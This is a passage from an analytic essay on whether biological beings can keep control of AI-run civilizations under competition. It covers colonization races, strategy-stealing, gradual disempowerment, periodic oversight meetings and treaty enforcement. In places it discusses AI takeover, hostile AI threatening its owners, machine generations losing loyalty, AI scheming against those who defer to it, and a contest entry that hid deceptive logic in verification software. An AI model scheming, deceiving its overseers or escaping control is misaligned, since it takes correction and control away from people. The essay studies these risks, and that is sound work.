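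Colonists at the frontier therefore come to value whatever keeps them there, and those who stop to build a lasting civilization fall behind. Hanson compared this to a wildfire that burns the easy kindling of the "cosmic commons" and leaves the slow-burning trunks mostly untouched.

Biological control is a handicap in this race if it makes *T* longer. Adding two years to each hundred-year generation would reduce a civilization's speed by about 2%. Suppose two civilizations 10 light years apart start expanding in every direction at the same moment, and one moves at 98% of the other's speed. The slower one arrives first only within a sphere of radius *dr*/(1 − *r*²), where *d* is the distance between the two homes and *r* is the ratio of the slower speed to the faster. Here the radius is about 250 light years. At the density of stars near the Sun, the sphere contains roughly a quarter of a million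 stars, and the faster civilization gets everything outside it. If the slower civilization moved at 90% of its rival's speed, the radius would be only about 47 light years.

So a civilization with a 2% handicap can lose nearly the whole galaxy, although in the growth model with *G* = 10^20 the same handicap would only reduce its odds to about 40% of their starting value. But the delay may be avoidable. Hanson's colonists spend time at each oasis building up resources, and a biological assembly could debate the next destination during that time. If the debate ended before the ships were ready, it would add nothing to *T*.

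*Space races*, a later paper on fast settlement, points out that ships in Hanson's model travel short distances, so selection can act over many generations. If ships could travel very far in one flight, a civilization could settle a large region in a few generations with limited resources, and its colonists would have less opportunity to evolve into pure racers. However, this wouldn't help a slow civilization whose neighbour was faster from the beginning.

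Hanson acknowledged that he had left out property rights among colonies and other forms of coordination. He had also given little attention to slower waves of colonists, who could live on the poorer oases that the first wave passes over. Hanson (2008) later wrote that our descendants' behaviour will depend on how strongly they coordinate during a crucial era. His model describes a race without coordination, so we can't use it to work out how much coordination would prevent one.

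### How farming displaced foraging

Assadi calls a future evolutionary if competition takes the world in a direction that almost no one would have chosen. Such a future need not be bad. Competition alone doesn't make a future evolutionary, since people may set up markets and elections on purpose. The future would be evolutionary if societies gave up control by biological beings only because they feared their rivals, and almost nobody had wanted this, but not if people gladly uploaded themselves, as Dick imagined. Competition can also change what people value, so a later generation might be free to choose its future but would choose with values that competition had already shaped.

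Assadi's main historical example is the spread of farming. Farmers got more food from a given area than hunter-gatherers, so they could support more people and tended to win fights over land. Over thousands of years, hunter-gatherers had to move away, take up farming or die. Early farmers were often malnourished and sick, and the writer Jared Diamond called the adoption of farming the worst mistake in human history. Assadi replies that it was not really a mistake, because nobody chose it for humanity.

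The evidence mostly supports this account. Bowles (2011), in *Cultivation of cereals by the first farmers*, compared the calories that foragers and farmers with hand tools got per hour of work. He accounted for grain processing time, storage losses, the long wait for a harvest and the risk of depending on few crops. The first farmers probably did no better per hour than foragers, and may have done considerably worse. The Santa Fe Institute's announcement of the study (2011) put foragers about 50% ahead. Much of the data came from recent farmers with better crops and metal tools, which probably made early farming look more productive than it was. Bowles suggested that farming spread because it contributed to population growth and military strength.

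The skeletal evidence that farmers were worse off is weaker. In *An integrative skeletal and paleogenomic analysis of stature variation*, Marciniak, Bergey and colleagues (2022) compared the height of each of 167 prehistoric Europeans with the height predicted from their genes. Relative to this prediction, people of the Neolithic, the period when farming arrived, were on average 3.8 cm shorter than earlier foragers. When the researchers also controlled for ancestry, the gap fell to 2.8 cm and was no longer statistically significant. *Multiproxy bioarchaeological data reveals interplay between growth, diet and population dynamics* notes that in many regions farmers and foragers differed less in body size, diet and disease than older studies had suggested.

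Farming could have spread through Europe because foragers learned it from their neighbours or because farmers moved in and had more children. According to *Local increases in admixture with hunter-gatherers*, genetic evidence moved the debate decisively towards migration. LaPolice, Williams and Huber (2025), in *Modeling the European Neolithic expansion suggests predominant within-group mating*, fitted simulations to the ancestry of 618 Neolithic Europeans, inferred from ancient DNA, and to the speed at which farming advanced, about 1 km a year. In the best-fitting simulation, fewer than one farmer in a thousand converted a forager in any year. The foragers' way of life disappeared in most places, but Europeans today still have 10–15% hunter-gatherer ancestry.

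Farming shows that a way of life can spread widely even if it makes the average person no better off. It is weaker evidence that a small disadvantage leads to displacement, because the foragers' disadvantage was very large. LaPolice and colleagues started their basic model with farmers living at twenty times the density of foragers, based on earlier estimates. A biologically governed civilization that lost 1% of its growth to slow decisions would be at a much smaller disadvantage. Farming also did not always replace foraging quickly. Bowles notes that many populations grew some of their food for a long time without fully relying on farming, and *Spread of the cycles* mentions societies that went back from farming to foraging.

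### Costly practices that survive today

Many modern practices seem to have survived competition despite being inefficient. Assadi's example is nuclear power, which many countries restrict more heavily than fossil fuels even though it is generally safer. These countries could probably have more energy and less illness from pollution if they relaxed the rules. Some features of religions and constitutions also last for centuries, though they do not seem to give anyone a competitive advantage.

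The survival of such practices is only weak evidence against the selection model, because the model predicts slow change at today's growth rates. If an economy grows at 3% a year and a rule reduces that growth by a fiftieth, the economy shrinks relative to its rivals by about 3% over 50 years, which few people would notice. Countries also rarely lose territory today because their neighbours grow faster. Modern history therefore shows that societies can survive with many inefficiencies for a century or two, but it is weak evidence about what would happen over thousands of years, or over a few decades of much faster growth.

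Assadi gives two reasons why this slack may be temporary. The first is that incomes may not stay high. Most of the world now lives far above subsistence, so people can spend part of their wealth on things that do not help them compete. But if a fixed stock of resources can yield only limited wealth, incomes must eventually stop rising, and population growth could then push them back down. Bostrom (2009) similarly argued that if present conditions stayed fixed, the economist Thomas Malthus would eventually be proved right that population growth keeps most people poor. He cited the Hutterites, a religious group that opposes birth control. Hutterite women had nine children on average, and the group grew even though many members left.

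Losing a small share of output can be more dangerous at subsistence than during growth. Suppose a society's rivals produce just enough to maintain what they have. If the society has the same needs but loses 10% of its output by keeping biological beings in charge, it can't maintain everything it has, so it shrinks while its rivals stay the same size. If its territory is secure, it can stabilize at a smaller population. If rivals can take over whatever it no longer maintains, it may keep shrinking until nothing is left.

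Assadi's other reason is that technology now changes too fast for selection to take full effect. A practice that gives an advantage with one generation of technology may become useless with the next before it has spread. If technological progress slows or stops, the most competitive institutions will have enough time to displace the rest. But a civilization with fixed technology would also face fewer new questions. Its biological members could settle many matters once, and their machines could apply the answers until someone wished to change them. Selection would then have more time to act on the control cost, but that cost would probably be smaller.

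## Whether owners could let AI compete for them

One reply to the displacement argument is that biological beings could let loyal AI compete for them and decide later what to do with the gains. Staying in control would then put them at almost no disadvantage. With delegation, the assembly that lost a star system after spending two years debating before its ships left could have sent them right away and debated what to do with the system during the voyage.

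### Copying a rival's strategy

The best-known form of this reply is the strategy-stealing assumption, from the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano. The assumption is that if an AI whose goals conflict with ours has a strategy for gaining influence over the long-run future, a group of humans with similar resources can copy it, or find an analogous one, and gain about as much influence. The influence has to be flexible, like energy or territory, so that its owners can use it for many purposes and need not choose one in advance.

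The researcher Jessica Taylor supplied the mathematical argument behind the assumption. Suppose 100 groups with equal resources and abilities compete for a fixed total of influence, under rules that treat them all alike. Human owners control 99 of the groups, and a hostile AI controls the other. If the number of possible strategies is finite, the game has an equilibrium in which all 100 groups play the same strategy, perhaps a randomized one. Each can then expect 1% of the influence, and no group can do better by switching alone. So if the 99 play this strategy, the hostile AI can expect at most 1% whatever it does, and the owners together can expect at least 99%.

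The same reasoning works against a larger rival. If the rival holds a quarter of all resources, the owners can split into three groups, each the size of the rival, and expect to end up with at least three quarters. But owners who start with less than half have no such guarantee. For example, when three equal players divide a prize by majority vote, any two can agree to leave the third with nothing, and the third gains nothing by copying them. The argument is therefore more reassuring for a society that has just built its first powerful AI than for one that meets several older, automated neighbours.

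Christiano also discussed many ways in which the assumption that competitors are symmetrical could fail. The most important is that people may not know how to make an AI both loyal and as capable as its rivals, which would give the rivals an intellectual advantage that nobody could copy. A hostile AI could also threaten to kill the owners, but the owners could not make an equally frightening threat against software with many backups. Christiano worried that people who care little about the distant future would give their resources to an AI with other goals because it seemed a good idea at the time.

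Another researcher, Wei Dai, argued that an AI that defers to its owners' mistakes will do worse than one that just pursues a goal, and that owners who cannot understand a subtle strategy can hardly tell their AI to copy it. Christiano replied that the owners need not understand the strategy, because they can ask the AI to make them money and keep them in control of the company and its profits. The AI could then use strategies far beyond its owners' understanding, but they would have to trust it to keep them in control as well as to make them money.

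### Whether patient settlers can keep up

In 2012 Carl Shulman applied similar reasoning to space. He imagined two neighbouring civilizations that begin to expand at about the same time. The Eudaimonians want to fill star systems with happy people, while the Locusts want only to expand as fast as possible. Shulman argued that the Eudaimonians could keep up almost perfectly if they did what the Locusts do and waited to create happy lives until they had reached the most distant accessible galaxies.

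The Eudaimonians' probes would have to carry some extra instructions, but any probe that can settle a new system already carries an enormous amount of data. Shulman estimated that the instructions might slow them by a trillionth, which would put them a hundredth of a light year behind after 10 billion light years. In the earlier example of two civilizations that start 10 light years apart, a 2% handicap confined the slower one to a sphere with a radius of about 250 light years. With a handicap of a trillionth, the radius would be 5 trillion light years. The expansion of the universe already puts everything beyond some billions of light years out of reach, so the Eudaimonians would lose almost nothing.

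The probes could also carry an order to obey later messages from home, which biological control would require. But if the probes travel at 99% of the speed of light and the assembly changes its mind ten years after they leave, its new order won't reach them until a thousand years after launch, unless they stop sooner.

In his 2013 essay *Why might the future be good?*, Christiano generalised the argument. Anyone who cares about the future has reason to survive, gather resources and resist attack, whatever they eventually want to do with those resources. He concluded that selection favours patience, not selfishness. Patient investors save more and end up with most of the wealth, and people who care about how the next century is governed work to shape that instead of seeking immediate victories.

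History seems to contradict this, since groups that value expansion for its own sake have often done best. Christiano gave two explanations. Animals, including humans, mostly pursue short-term goals, so in the past only creatures with an immediate drive to expand expanded reliably. People also cannot pass on their values accurately. Children form their own values, and over generations a charitable foundation drifts back towards the values of the people it hires from. Machines that plan far ahead and copy their goals exactly would have neither problem.

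One reader objected that machines with such stable values might be too inefficient to survive competition from other designs, even if they could survive as a singleton. Christiano answered that a competitor unable to reason about the future would be weak in the long run, unless it first won an irreversible victory, such as killing everyone else. He thought people would probably manage the transition to such machines with their long-term values intact, and put the probability between 50% and 90%.

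The essayist Brian Tomasik (2013), in *The Future of Darwinism*, accepted that altruists who plan far ahead may survive, but doubted they would win. He did not see how caring about events a million years from now would help anyone displace corporations and rich people who plan well over shorter periods. Selfish people who expect to live for billions of years would be just as patient as altruists. He also expected values to drift even where selection is weak, as they do today.

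Tomasik's doubts weaken Christiano's optimism about altruism more than they weaken the case for delegation, because to keep up with impatient rivals, biological owners only need machines that expand as fast as anyone's. Delegation removes the delay of waiting for biological beings, but making sure that the machines are loyal may cause a new delay. Owners who want each new generation of machines to share their aims have to check it before they trust it, while a rival content with any powerful successor can skip the check.

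### Losing influence without a rebellion

Owners whose machines do well abroad could still lose influence at home. *Gradual Disempowerment*, by Jan Kulveit and five colleagues, describes how this might happen. People influence their institutions openly, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy, but they also have influence because the institutions cannot work without them. Machines that can replace people weaken both kinds of influence.

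People now do most of the work and most of the buying. Wages make up about 60% of US output, and consumer spending about 70%. If machines do the work, people lose their wages, and firms have less reason to produce what people want. People might still grow richer while directing a shrinking share of the economy. In a worse case, machines could use land and energy so profitably that people could no longer afford enough of either.

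Culture has depended on people too. A belief that ruins the communities holding it tends to disappear with them, which has limited how harmful beliefs can become. Machines that create and spread ideas among themselves could keep spreading such a belief no matter how much it hurt people.

Even dictatorships need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, who can refuse to cooperate. Governments that are funded by oil need their citizens less and can more easily ignore them. A state that taxed AI companies and used machines as police could do almost entirely without its citizens' help.

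Kulveit and colleagues argue that pressure can spread between the economy, the state and culture, so a healthy state might fail to correct a bad economy, or a healthy culture a bad state. Companies that profit from replacing people can pay for lobbying and advertising, as the tobacco industry did for decades. Remedies can also create new weaknesses. If the state supports everyone who has lost their wages, citizens lose their economic leverage over the government, and it gains leverage over them. *Position* (2026) proposes a tax on the use of AI and concludes that legislators must pass it before governments lose their reasons to look after citizens. But a government that later lost those reasons could repeal the tax.

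This is a serious danger for ordinary citizens, but biological beings would still be in control if a few of them owned everything and their machines obeyed them. The argument that delegation fails is therefore incomplete without an explanation of how those few would lose control too.

### Living on capital while AI competes

The researcher Tom Davidson makes this objection in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*. If AI receives no wages, all income goes to the owners of capital, who are human. If AI receives wages, he expects them to fall close to the cost of the computers it runs on, because anyone can make more copies. Governments could tax whatever was left. He also doesn't see why competition would favour AI that owns property, since a person can compete by letting an AI make as much money as possible without oversight and still own the money.

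The leaders of the main states and AI companies might number only a few dozen. Davidson expects them to have truthful AI advisers that would warn them if they were about to lose control, and he thinks such a small group could probably agree to prevent it. If they couldn't agree, they might have their brains scanned or retreat to a bunker while their AI competed economically or militarily for them, and later take over what it had won. He guesses that all humans losing power despite well-aligned AI is about ten times less likely than an extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

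A leader who waits as a brain scan is no longer a biological being, so only the bunker keeps biological beings in charge. The bunker would need few resources, since all of humanity now uses about one part in twenty trillion of the Sun's energy output. A civilization that captured much of that output could support its biological members and still grow almost as fast.

But the bunker does not protect its occupants' property. Kulveit replied to Davidson that living on capital makes people more dependent on a state that enforces their rights, and that a formal right can outlast the power behind it. His Majesty's Revenue and Customs still collects British taxes in the king's name, but the king has little say in how they are spent. Another commenter pointed out that English kings lost their power visibly, since Charles I was executed and James II was deposed. Owners might likewise see a challenge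 coming, and loyal machines could help them resist it. But if the machines that enforce property rights belong to the state, owners need both those machines and their own to be loyal.

People who work can also recover from a theft more easily than people who live on capital. A worker who loses her savings still has her wages, as a reply on Kulveit's behalf noted, while a pensioner who loses his pension may starve. Investments can also fail without theft. *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment* grants that humanity might live well as a class of owners, but disputes that ownership would be enough to keep it in charge. Kulveit adds that it is hard to own a fair share of an economy whose technology is changing radically, because the most valuable companies of the next decade may not exist yet. Davidson answers that AI would choose people's investments for them. That should work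 for owners whose AI is as good as anyone's and who can buy what it recommends.

Owners may also give property to AI. *How to Count AIs* (2026), a legal paper, considers corporations that AI runs and people own. An owner who disliked what the AI was doing could take out all the assets as dividends and close the corporation, the kind of veto that delegation requires. But the owner of a profitable corporation might prefer to pay the AI a salary that it could spend on its own goals. In the growth model, a salary of 1% of the profits has the same effect on the owner as a control cost of 1%. An AI that reinvested its salary would gradually become a rival, but the owner could still stop paying it.

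### Owners who change their minds

The leaders in Davidson's argument want to keep control and only need to work out how, but competition might change what they want. One of the paper's authors suggested that a leader might knowingly let an AI take over after a hundred years in return for wealth and power until then. Each leader who agreed to this would make it harder for others to refuse, because they too would need power in the short term to survive. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, expects people to voluntarily give AI more and more power, even if it is aligned with its users and developers. David Duvenaud, another of the paper's authors, similarly argued in an interview recorded in August 2025 that people could lose control even if every AI did exactly as it was told.

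The change may begin while people are still working alongside AI. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use AI assistants, suggests that humans will probably compete with teams of people and AI before they compete with AI alone. If these teams are more productive but their output reflects their human members' values less well, important work will come to reflect those values less, even with people still involved.

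Davidson also tried to make the strongest case he could against his own view. In his story, people come to believe whatever justifies the most profitable use of AI. Some decide that machines deserve to inherit the world, while others stop caring what happens 20 years from now. Companies stop selling AI that tells customers unwelcome truths, and even their own executives no longer hear warnings. He found the story coherent but unlikely, partly because large cultural changes often happen as older generations die, and people in this future might live very long. He also expected employees to want truthful AI for their own use. These objections are reasonable over a few decades but much weaker over thousands of years, because any generation could permanently give up control.

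Davidson and the paper differ less on what happens if loyal AI performs worse than other AI. One of the paper's co-authors said his main worry was that safer AI would perform much worse, so competition would stop people from using it even if they knew how to build it. Davidson agreed that competitive pressure to hand power to misaligned AI is a real danger. His confidence depends on loyal AI being about as good as any other, which strategy-stealing also requires.

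### Checking in once a decade

Suppose the assembly hands its civilization to AI and meets for 36 days every ten years. The civilization would lose about 1% of its working time if all work stopped for the meetings, and almost nothing if the machines kept working.

At a growth rate of 5% a year, the civilization's resources grow by about 65% between meetings. At 100%, they multiply by about 22,000, so nearly everything the assembly governs is new to it. If the machines think a thousand times as fast as the members, they also do the equivalent of 10,000 years of thinking between meetings.

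The assembly can still choose which star systems to settle next, cancel projects, or tell the machines to stop growing and spend everything on the biological population. But it can't undo a war that the machines started in the second year, or get back a system they traded away if the new owner refuses. It could forbid such acts without its consent, but then the machines would have to wait up to ten years or call a special meeting, which would bring back some of the disadvantage of controlling them. It could instead give them standing rules, such as permission to return fire but not to attack first. The machines could apply these rules without delay, but the rules would help only in situations that the members foresaw.

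A meeting lets the assembly change its goals, but Chin and colleagues list other requirements for control, and the arrangement is weak on these. The assembly needs to observe the situation, decide and act on the decision, but it sees the situation mainly through reports that its machines have written. It also needs enough time to react, and it doesn't have that for anything that becomes permanent within ten years. Finally, the parts of the system, including machines that other machines designed after the last meeting, must have goals close enough to the assembly's.

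Even rare failures to pass on the owners' goals add up. Suppose the machines design a new generation every month, and each generation has a one in 10,000 chance of irreversibly losing its loyalty to the assembly. The chance of a failure is about 1.2% over a decade and about 70% over a thousand years. Keeping the thousand-year risk below 10% would require a failure rate of less than about one in 114,000 per generation. Meetings reduce the risk if the members can find and repair a fault before it becomes irreversible. Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?* considers AI that makes strategic decisions and does nearly all the work of building its successors. Such an AI must not be scheming against the people who rely on it. It must also be good enough at aligning the next generation, because even a loyal machine can build a disloyal successor by mistake.

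The members are also a risk, because they could vote to give up the assembly's powers forever. If the chance of that is 1% at each meeting, the chance that the assembly still has its powers after 100 meetings is about 37%. The assembly could require several votes in different decades before any permanent transfer, which would protect it from a temporary panic but not from a lasting change in its members' values.

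Delegation still counts as biological control if the owners could change the main goals at their next meeting, the machines would obey, and enough would remain undecided for the change to matter. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) draws a similar distinction, noting that people often delegate decisions while keeping ways to change the objectives, the rules and who has authority, and that a temporary interruption of control is not a permanent loss. By this standard, leaders who can leave their bunker and give new orders are still in control, but those who must stay inside until the competition ends depend on machines that may not return control to them.

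The assembly can test its authority only by ordering something the machines would not otherwise do. It could order them to dismantle a profitable fleet against their advice, for example, but it would need its own inspectors to check whether they had. Disloyal machines could still pass this test if they were patient enough to sacrifice a fleet.

Even perfectly loyal AI systems might keep advising their owners to delay spending their gains. If every rival reinvests all it produces, a civilization that starts to spend falls behind, so each time the owners met, the systems might truthfully recommend waiting another ten years. The owners would have the right to refuse, but refusing would be safe only if their rivals also agreed to stop reinvesting everything, or if a weaker civilization could defend what it already had.

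## Whether independent powers could agree to keep biological control

An assembly can safely spend its gains if its rivals agree to spend theirs and keep their word. If two neighbouring civilizations sign a treaty to keep biological beings in charge of their main decisions, both bear the burden of maintaining that control, so neither falls behind. But no higher authority can punish a violation, and either side might grow faster by secretly letting its machines decide.

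### When cooperation can last

The standard model of this problem is the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect. Here a civilization cooperates by keeping biological control and defects by abandoning it. There are four possible payoffs:

- *T* (temptation) goes to a player who defects while the other cooperates.
- *R* (reward) goes to each player if both cooperate.
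- *P* (punishment) goes to each player if both defect.
- *S* (the sucker's payoff) goes to a player who cooperates while the other defects.

*T* is the largest, followed by *R*, *P* and *S*. If the players meet only once, each does better by defecting, whatever the other does, so both defect and get *P*, although both would have preferred *R*.

Neighbours meet again and again, so a player who defects today may pay for it later. Let δ, a number between 0 and 1, be the weight a player gives to the next round compared with the present one. It is low if the player is impatient or the relationship may soon end. Suppose both players cooperate until one of them defects, and from then on both defect forever. Cooperating in every round is worth *R* + δ*R* + δ²*R* + …, which adds up to *R*/(1 − δ). Defecting now brings *T* once and *P* in every later round, which is worth *T* + δ*P*/(1 − δ). Cooperating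 is at least as good when

δ ≥ (*T* − *R*)/(*T* − *P*).

If *R* is 10, *T* is 12 and *P* is 4, δ must be at least 2/8, or 0.25. A round lasts as long as it takes to discover a defection and respond. For a civilization that values each year 3% less than the year before, δ is 0.25 when a round lasts about 45 years. Cooperation could therefore last even if cheating took decades to discover, as long as the victim could still punish it.

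So the condition shows only that a divided civilization can cooperate. If each side expects the other to defect, both will, however patient they are. Cooperation also unravels if everyone knows which round is the last. Nobody can be punished for defecting in that round, so everyone defects in it, which removes the reason to cooperate in the round before, and so on back to the start. A race for star systems has something like a last round, when somebody claims the last free system. If the punishment for defecting lasts forever, a single false alarm can also end the treaty.

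Cheating is less tempting when biological control sacrifices little output. If biological beings make decisions rarely and lose only 0.1% of output by keeping control, a cheat gains little. An assembly that hands everything to its machines also loses the control that the treaty protects. If it values that control more than the advantage it would gain, its payoff from cheating (*T*) is smaller than its payoff from mutual compliance (*R*), and it has no reason to cheat while its neighbour complies. It might still cheat out of fear that the neighbour will, or automate only its war fleet and hope to take back control after winning.

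Assadi adds that wealth may make bargains easier, because people seem to value each extra unit less as they get richer. Suppose a civilization owns half of all resources and its satisfaction rises with their logarithm. Defecting can at most double what it owns, which adds ln 2, or about 0.69, to its satisfaction. If it fails and loses 99% of what it has, its satisfaction falls by ln 100, or about 4.6. The gamble is worthwhile only if the chance of success is above 87%. Machines that simply maximized their resources would take it at about even odds. Biological governments might therefore have more reason to trust each other than to trust automated rivals, though Assadi warns that this feature of human psychology may change.

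### How soon others must discover cheating

If one defection wins a decisive lead, the victim can no longer punish it. The winner then gets *T*, or something better, in every later round, so it gains by defecting however much it cares about the future. More generally, suppose a defection has a chance *w* of winning a decisive lead, and the winner gets *T* from then on. The condition becomes

δ ≥ (*T* − *R*)/((1 − *w*)(*T* − *P*)).

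With the same payoffs, δ must be at least 0.5 if *w* is 50%. If *w* is above 75%, δ would have to exceed 1, so even a perfectly patient player would defect.

The chance of winning depends on how long a cheat can grow before others notice. Suppose it starts level with its rivals and outgrows them at a rate *a*. After *t* years it is e^(*at*) times as large as they are. If a lead of *M* times is decisive, the others must discover the cheating within

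ln(*M*)/*a* years.

| Decisive lead | *a* = 0.005 a year | *a* = 0.1 a year | *a* = 1 a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| *M* = 2 | 139 years | 7 years | 8 months |
| *M* = 10 | 461 years | 23 years | 2.3 years |

In the growth model for the control cost, *a* is the cost multiplied by the growth rate. With a cost of 10%, *a* is 0.005 if the economy grows 5% a year and 0.1 if it grows 100%. It would reach 1 only if growth were 1,000% a year. A treaty that would be easy to police in today's economy could therefore become very hard to police once machines speed up growth, even if the control cost stayed the same.

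The limit has to cover the time needed to respond to a violation as well as the time needed to discover it. An assembly that debates for two years can't respond in time to a cheat that needs eight months to win. It would have to decide in advance what its machines should do when they find a violation, much as the Chicago exchange had already written the rule that halted trading in 2010. Growth figures alone may also give too little warning. After a year, a cheat with an *a* of 0.1 is only about 10% ahead, which could be luck. With an *a* of 1, it is 2.7 times as large as its rivals by then, which would be obvious but too late.

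Allies have more time if they act together. If one of ten equal powers cheats, it starts with a ninth of what the other nine own. To own twice as much as they do combined, it has to increase that ratio 18-fold, which takes 29 years at an *a* of 0.1 and almost three years at an *a* of 1. But a larger alliance also has more potential cheats. If each of ten members has a 1% chance of cheating in any year, the chance that at least one does that year is almost 10%.

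Inspection cannot remove the delay that distance adds between stars. Evidence of cheating takes ten years to reach a neighbour ten light years away, and the response takes at least another ten to travel back. If a cheat needs a two-to-one lead to conquer its neighbour, the neighbour can respond in time only if *a* is below about 0.035. But distance may also make conquest harder, which would raise the lead a cheat needs.

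### Why rational powers fail to reach agreements

War destroys things that both sides want, so two rational governments should normally be able to find a settlement that both prefer to fighting. In 1995 the political scientist James Fearon identified two obstacles that can prevent this, private information and commitment problems. Assadi uses them to judge whether future powers could restrain themselves without a world government.

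Suppose two powers dispute 100 star systems, and each would lose the equivalent of ten systems by fighting a war. If both believe one side has a 60% chance of winning, that side expects 50 systems' worth from a war and the other expects 30. Any peaceful split that gives the favoured side between 50 and 70 systems is better for both. But if each believes it has a 70% chance of winning, each expects 60 from fighting, and no division of the 100 systems can give both that much.

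They could correct such a mistake by sharing what they know about their own strength. But a government has reason to exaggerate, and sometimes it can't prove a true claim without weakening itself. For example, Assadi notes that the United States might find it hard to prove that its nuclear forces would survive a first strike without making them easier to destroy. A treaty on biological control would raise the same difficulty, because a civilization might have to open its command systems to a rival to show that biological beings really make its decisions.

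Commitments can fail even when both sides have the same information. If the favoured power receives 60 of the 100 systems, it becomes stronger and may soon demand more, and no court can hold a sovereign state to the bargain. Similarly, a civilization that promises to keep biological control can't guarantee that a later government will do so.

Assadi considers technologies that might help. Reliable lie detectors would let leaders show that they mean what they say, but current methods work poorly. Cryptographic proofs might establish a fact about a weapon without revealing its design. Governments could also put money in escrow, with a third party returning it only if they comply, as Jon Hovi and his collaborators have proposed for environmental treaties. The deposit would have to be worth more to a government than anything it could gain by cheating. No deposit would be large enough to deter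 a government that could gain a decisive lead by cheating, because it could then take the money back.

Rivals might also jointly build machines to enforce their treaty, an idea Assadi takes from Bostrom and Shulman. Such machines could respond much faster than an assembly. But if the assembly could switch them off, its promise would be no more binding than before, and if it couldn't, it would have lost some of its power to overrule machines. That loss might be acceptable if the machines did nothing except stop civilizations from abandoning biological control, just as a constitution can forbid a parliament to abolish elections.

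Each side would also have to be sure that the other had not tampered with the shared machines. Assadi describes a 2015 programming contest, held with the Nuclear Threat Initiative, whose entrants wrote deceptive software for an imaginary disarmament treaty. In the scenario, inspectors measure an object and a program compares the result with a measurement of a trusted object. To protect secrets, the program reports only whether the object counts as a nuclear weapon. The winning program looked legitimate to expert readers but secretly changed how much of the data it compared. An object with very little nuclear material could therefore pass as a warhead, which would have let a country dismantle fakes and keep its real weapons.

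The researcher Lennart Heim pointed out that this trick might have failed in a programming language that allows mathematical proof of what a program does. But such a proof shows only that a program meets its written specification, and the two sides could still misread the specification or overlook a gap in it. A program that checks for biological control would be much harder to specify than one that recognizes a warhead, because it would have to distinguish an official who makes a decision from one who signs whatever the machines recommend.

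Some writers expect advanced AI systems to cooperate almost perfectly, because they could show each other their code and modify themselves to keep a promise. Assadi is not convinced. He writes that if future systems resemble today's neural networks, they may learn little more from each other's code than we learn from each other's brains. He also thinks it is too early to say whether technology will make honesty or deception easier.

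### How restraint has depended on the gain

Past agreements to give up an advantage have mostly lasted where cheating would have brought little or taken a long time to pay.

| Case | What a defector could gain | When the gain would arrive | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fishery at Alanya, Turkey | A better catch | The same day | The fishers enforced the rules themselves |
| CFCs, chemicals that damage the ozone layer | Somewhat cheaper products | Soon | Countries phased them out, with some cheating |
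| Human cloning | Uncertain | Decades or centuries | Restraint has lasted about one generation |
| Nuclear weapons | A large military advantage | Within years | Nine countries have them, and most others do without |

In the 1970s, fishers in Alanya divided the sea into numbered places and drew lots for them. Each licensed fisher moved to the next place every day, so everyone had a turn at the good ones over the year. Assadi uses this case, from the political scientist Elinor Ostrom, to show that people can protect a shared resource without an outside enforcer. But no catch could have made one fisher strong enough to ignore all the others, and the system was very easy to police because a fisher who took a better place would usually meet the person whose turn it was.

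The campaign against CFCs is a better guide to cheating between countries. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of one banned CFC had been rising since about 2012, and later measurements traced much of the increase to eastern China. The emissions then fell again. The agreement survived about six years of undiscovered cheating because the cheating produced cheap insulating foam, which doesn't help a country conquer its neighbours. With an *a* of 0.1 and a decisive lead of two to one, six years would have used up almost all the time available.

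Secret weapons programmes can last for decades. The 1972 treaty banning biological weapons had no system of inspections, and the Soviet Union joined it but secretly ran a large programme until about 1992. Other governments suspected this but could not prove it. The programme didn't give the Soviet Union a decisive lead, but secretly automating its military decisions for 20 years might have.

Nuclear weapons are the hardest case to classify. Several countries built them despite international pressure, as one would expect when the gain is large. Yet most countries that could have built them did not. Many of these countries have a nuclear-armed ally, so their restraint depends partly on a stronger power's protection. The International Atomic Energy Agency can help a country with civilian nuclear power and withhold that help if it finds a weapons programme, but it can't use force, as Assadi notes.

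### Whether full automation is inevitable

The founders of Mechanize, a company that wants to automate the whole economy, think agreements will fail where it matters most. In *The future of AI is already written*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) compare humanity to a stream running into a valley, which barriers can delay but not stop. They note that inventors often make the same discovery independently, as an American and a Frenchman did in 1886 when they found the same process for making aluminium.

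They explain the apparent exceptions by how much people give up. Countries could restrict nuclear energy because coal, oil and gas do nearly the same job, but they built nuclear weapons because those had no close substitute. Cloning might take decades or centuries to produce a competitive advantage, so one generation of restraint is weak evidence. By contrast, when Britain banned the export of industrial machinery in the early 19th century, smugglers took the designs abroad. Barnett and colleagues expect AI that replaces workers to bring gains so large and quick that any country refusing it will fall far behind.

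Drago, in *Technocalvinism*, replies that this thesis can't be tested. If people develop a technology, Mechanize can say that its advantage was decisive, and if they don't, that the advantage was too small or too slow. He also gives examples of societies that left useful inventions unused, such as Mesoamerica, where people put wheels on toys but not on carts. Governments subsidized solar and wind power for years before these could compete with fossil fuels, which Drago takes as proof that people can steer technology.

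The broad thesis is fairly criticized as untestable, but Barnett and colleagues' narrower point can be tested by estimating the size and speed of the advantage before knowing what people did. Calculating the detection limit requires the same estimates. The history of solar power also supports both sides. People changed the direction of technology, but they did it by making the alternative cheap enough that countries could switch without losing much. For biological control, the equivalent would be research that lowers the control cost, such as better ways for machines to explain their plans, which would reduce the temptation to cheat.

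Drago wants companies to build AI that assists people at work instead of replacing them. He argues that such tools would improve quickly because they would have more customers, and that they could compete for a long time, though he doesn't claim they always will. Part of his evidence is that AI agents were clumsy in 2025, but they have become much more capable since. Both essays have a commercial side. Mechanize's ends with a job advertisement, and Drago co-founded a company that makes AI for individual users.

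The dispute is mainly about jobs, so biological beings could keep control even if Mechanize is right. Barnett and colleagues imagine a thousand robots cleaning a thousand rooms without a human worker. Somebody can still own the rooms and decide that they should be clean. Drago's proposal would require a person in every task, which is more expensive and would be harder to maintain by treaty. But if all work were automated, people would still lose the leverage that *Gradual Disempowerment* describes.

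### Promises about weapons

Governments already discuss one form of biological control, the rule that a person must decide on the use of force. They have gone furthest on nuclear launch. In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. According to Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026), governments have found it fairly easy to disavow machines that launch nuclear weapons on their own, but they have not formally committed to renouncing such machines.

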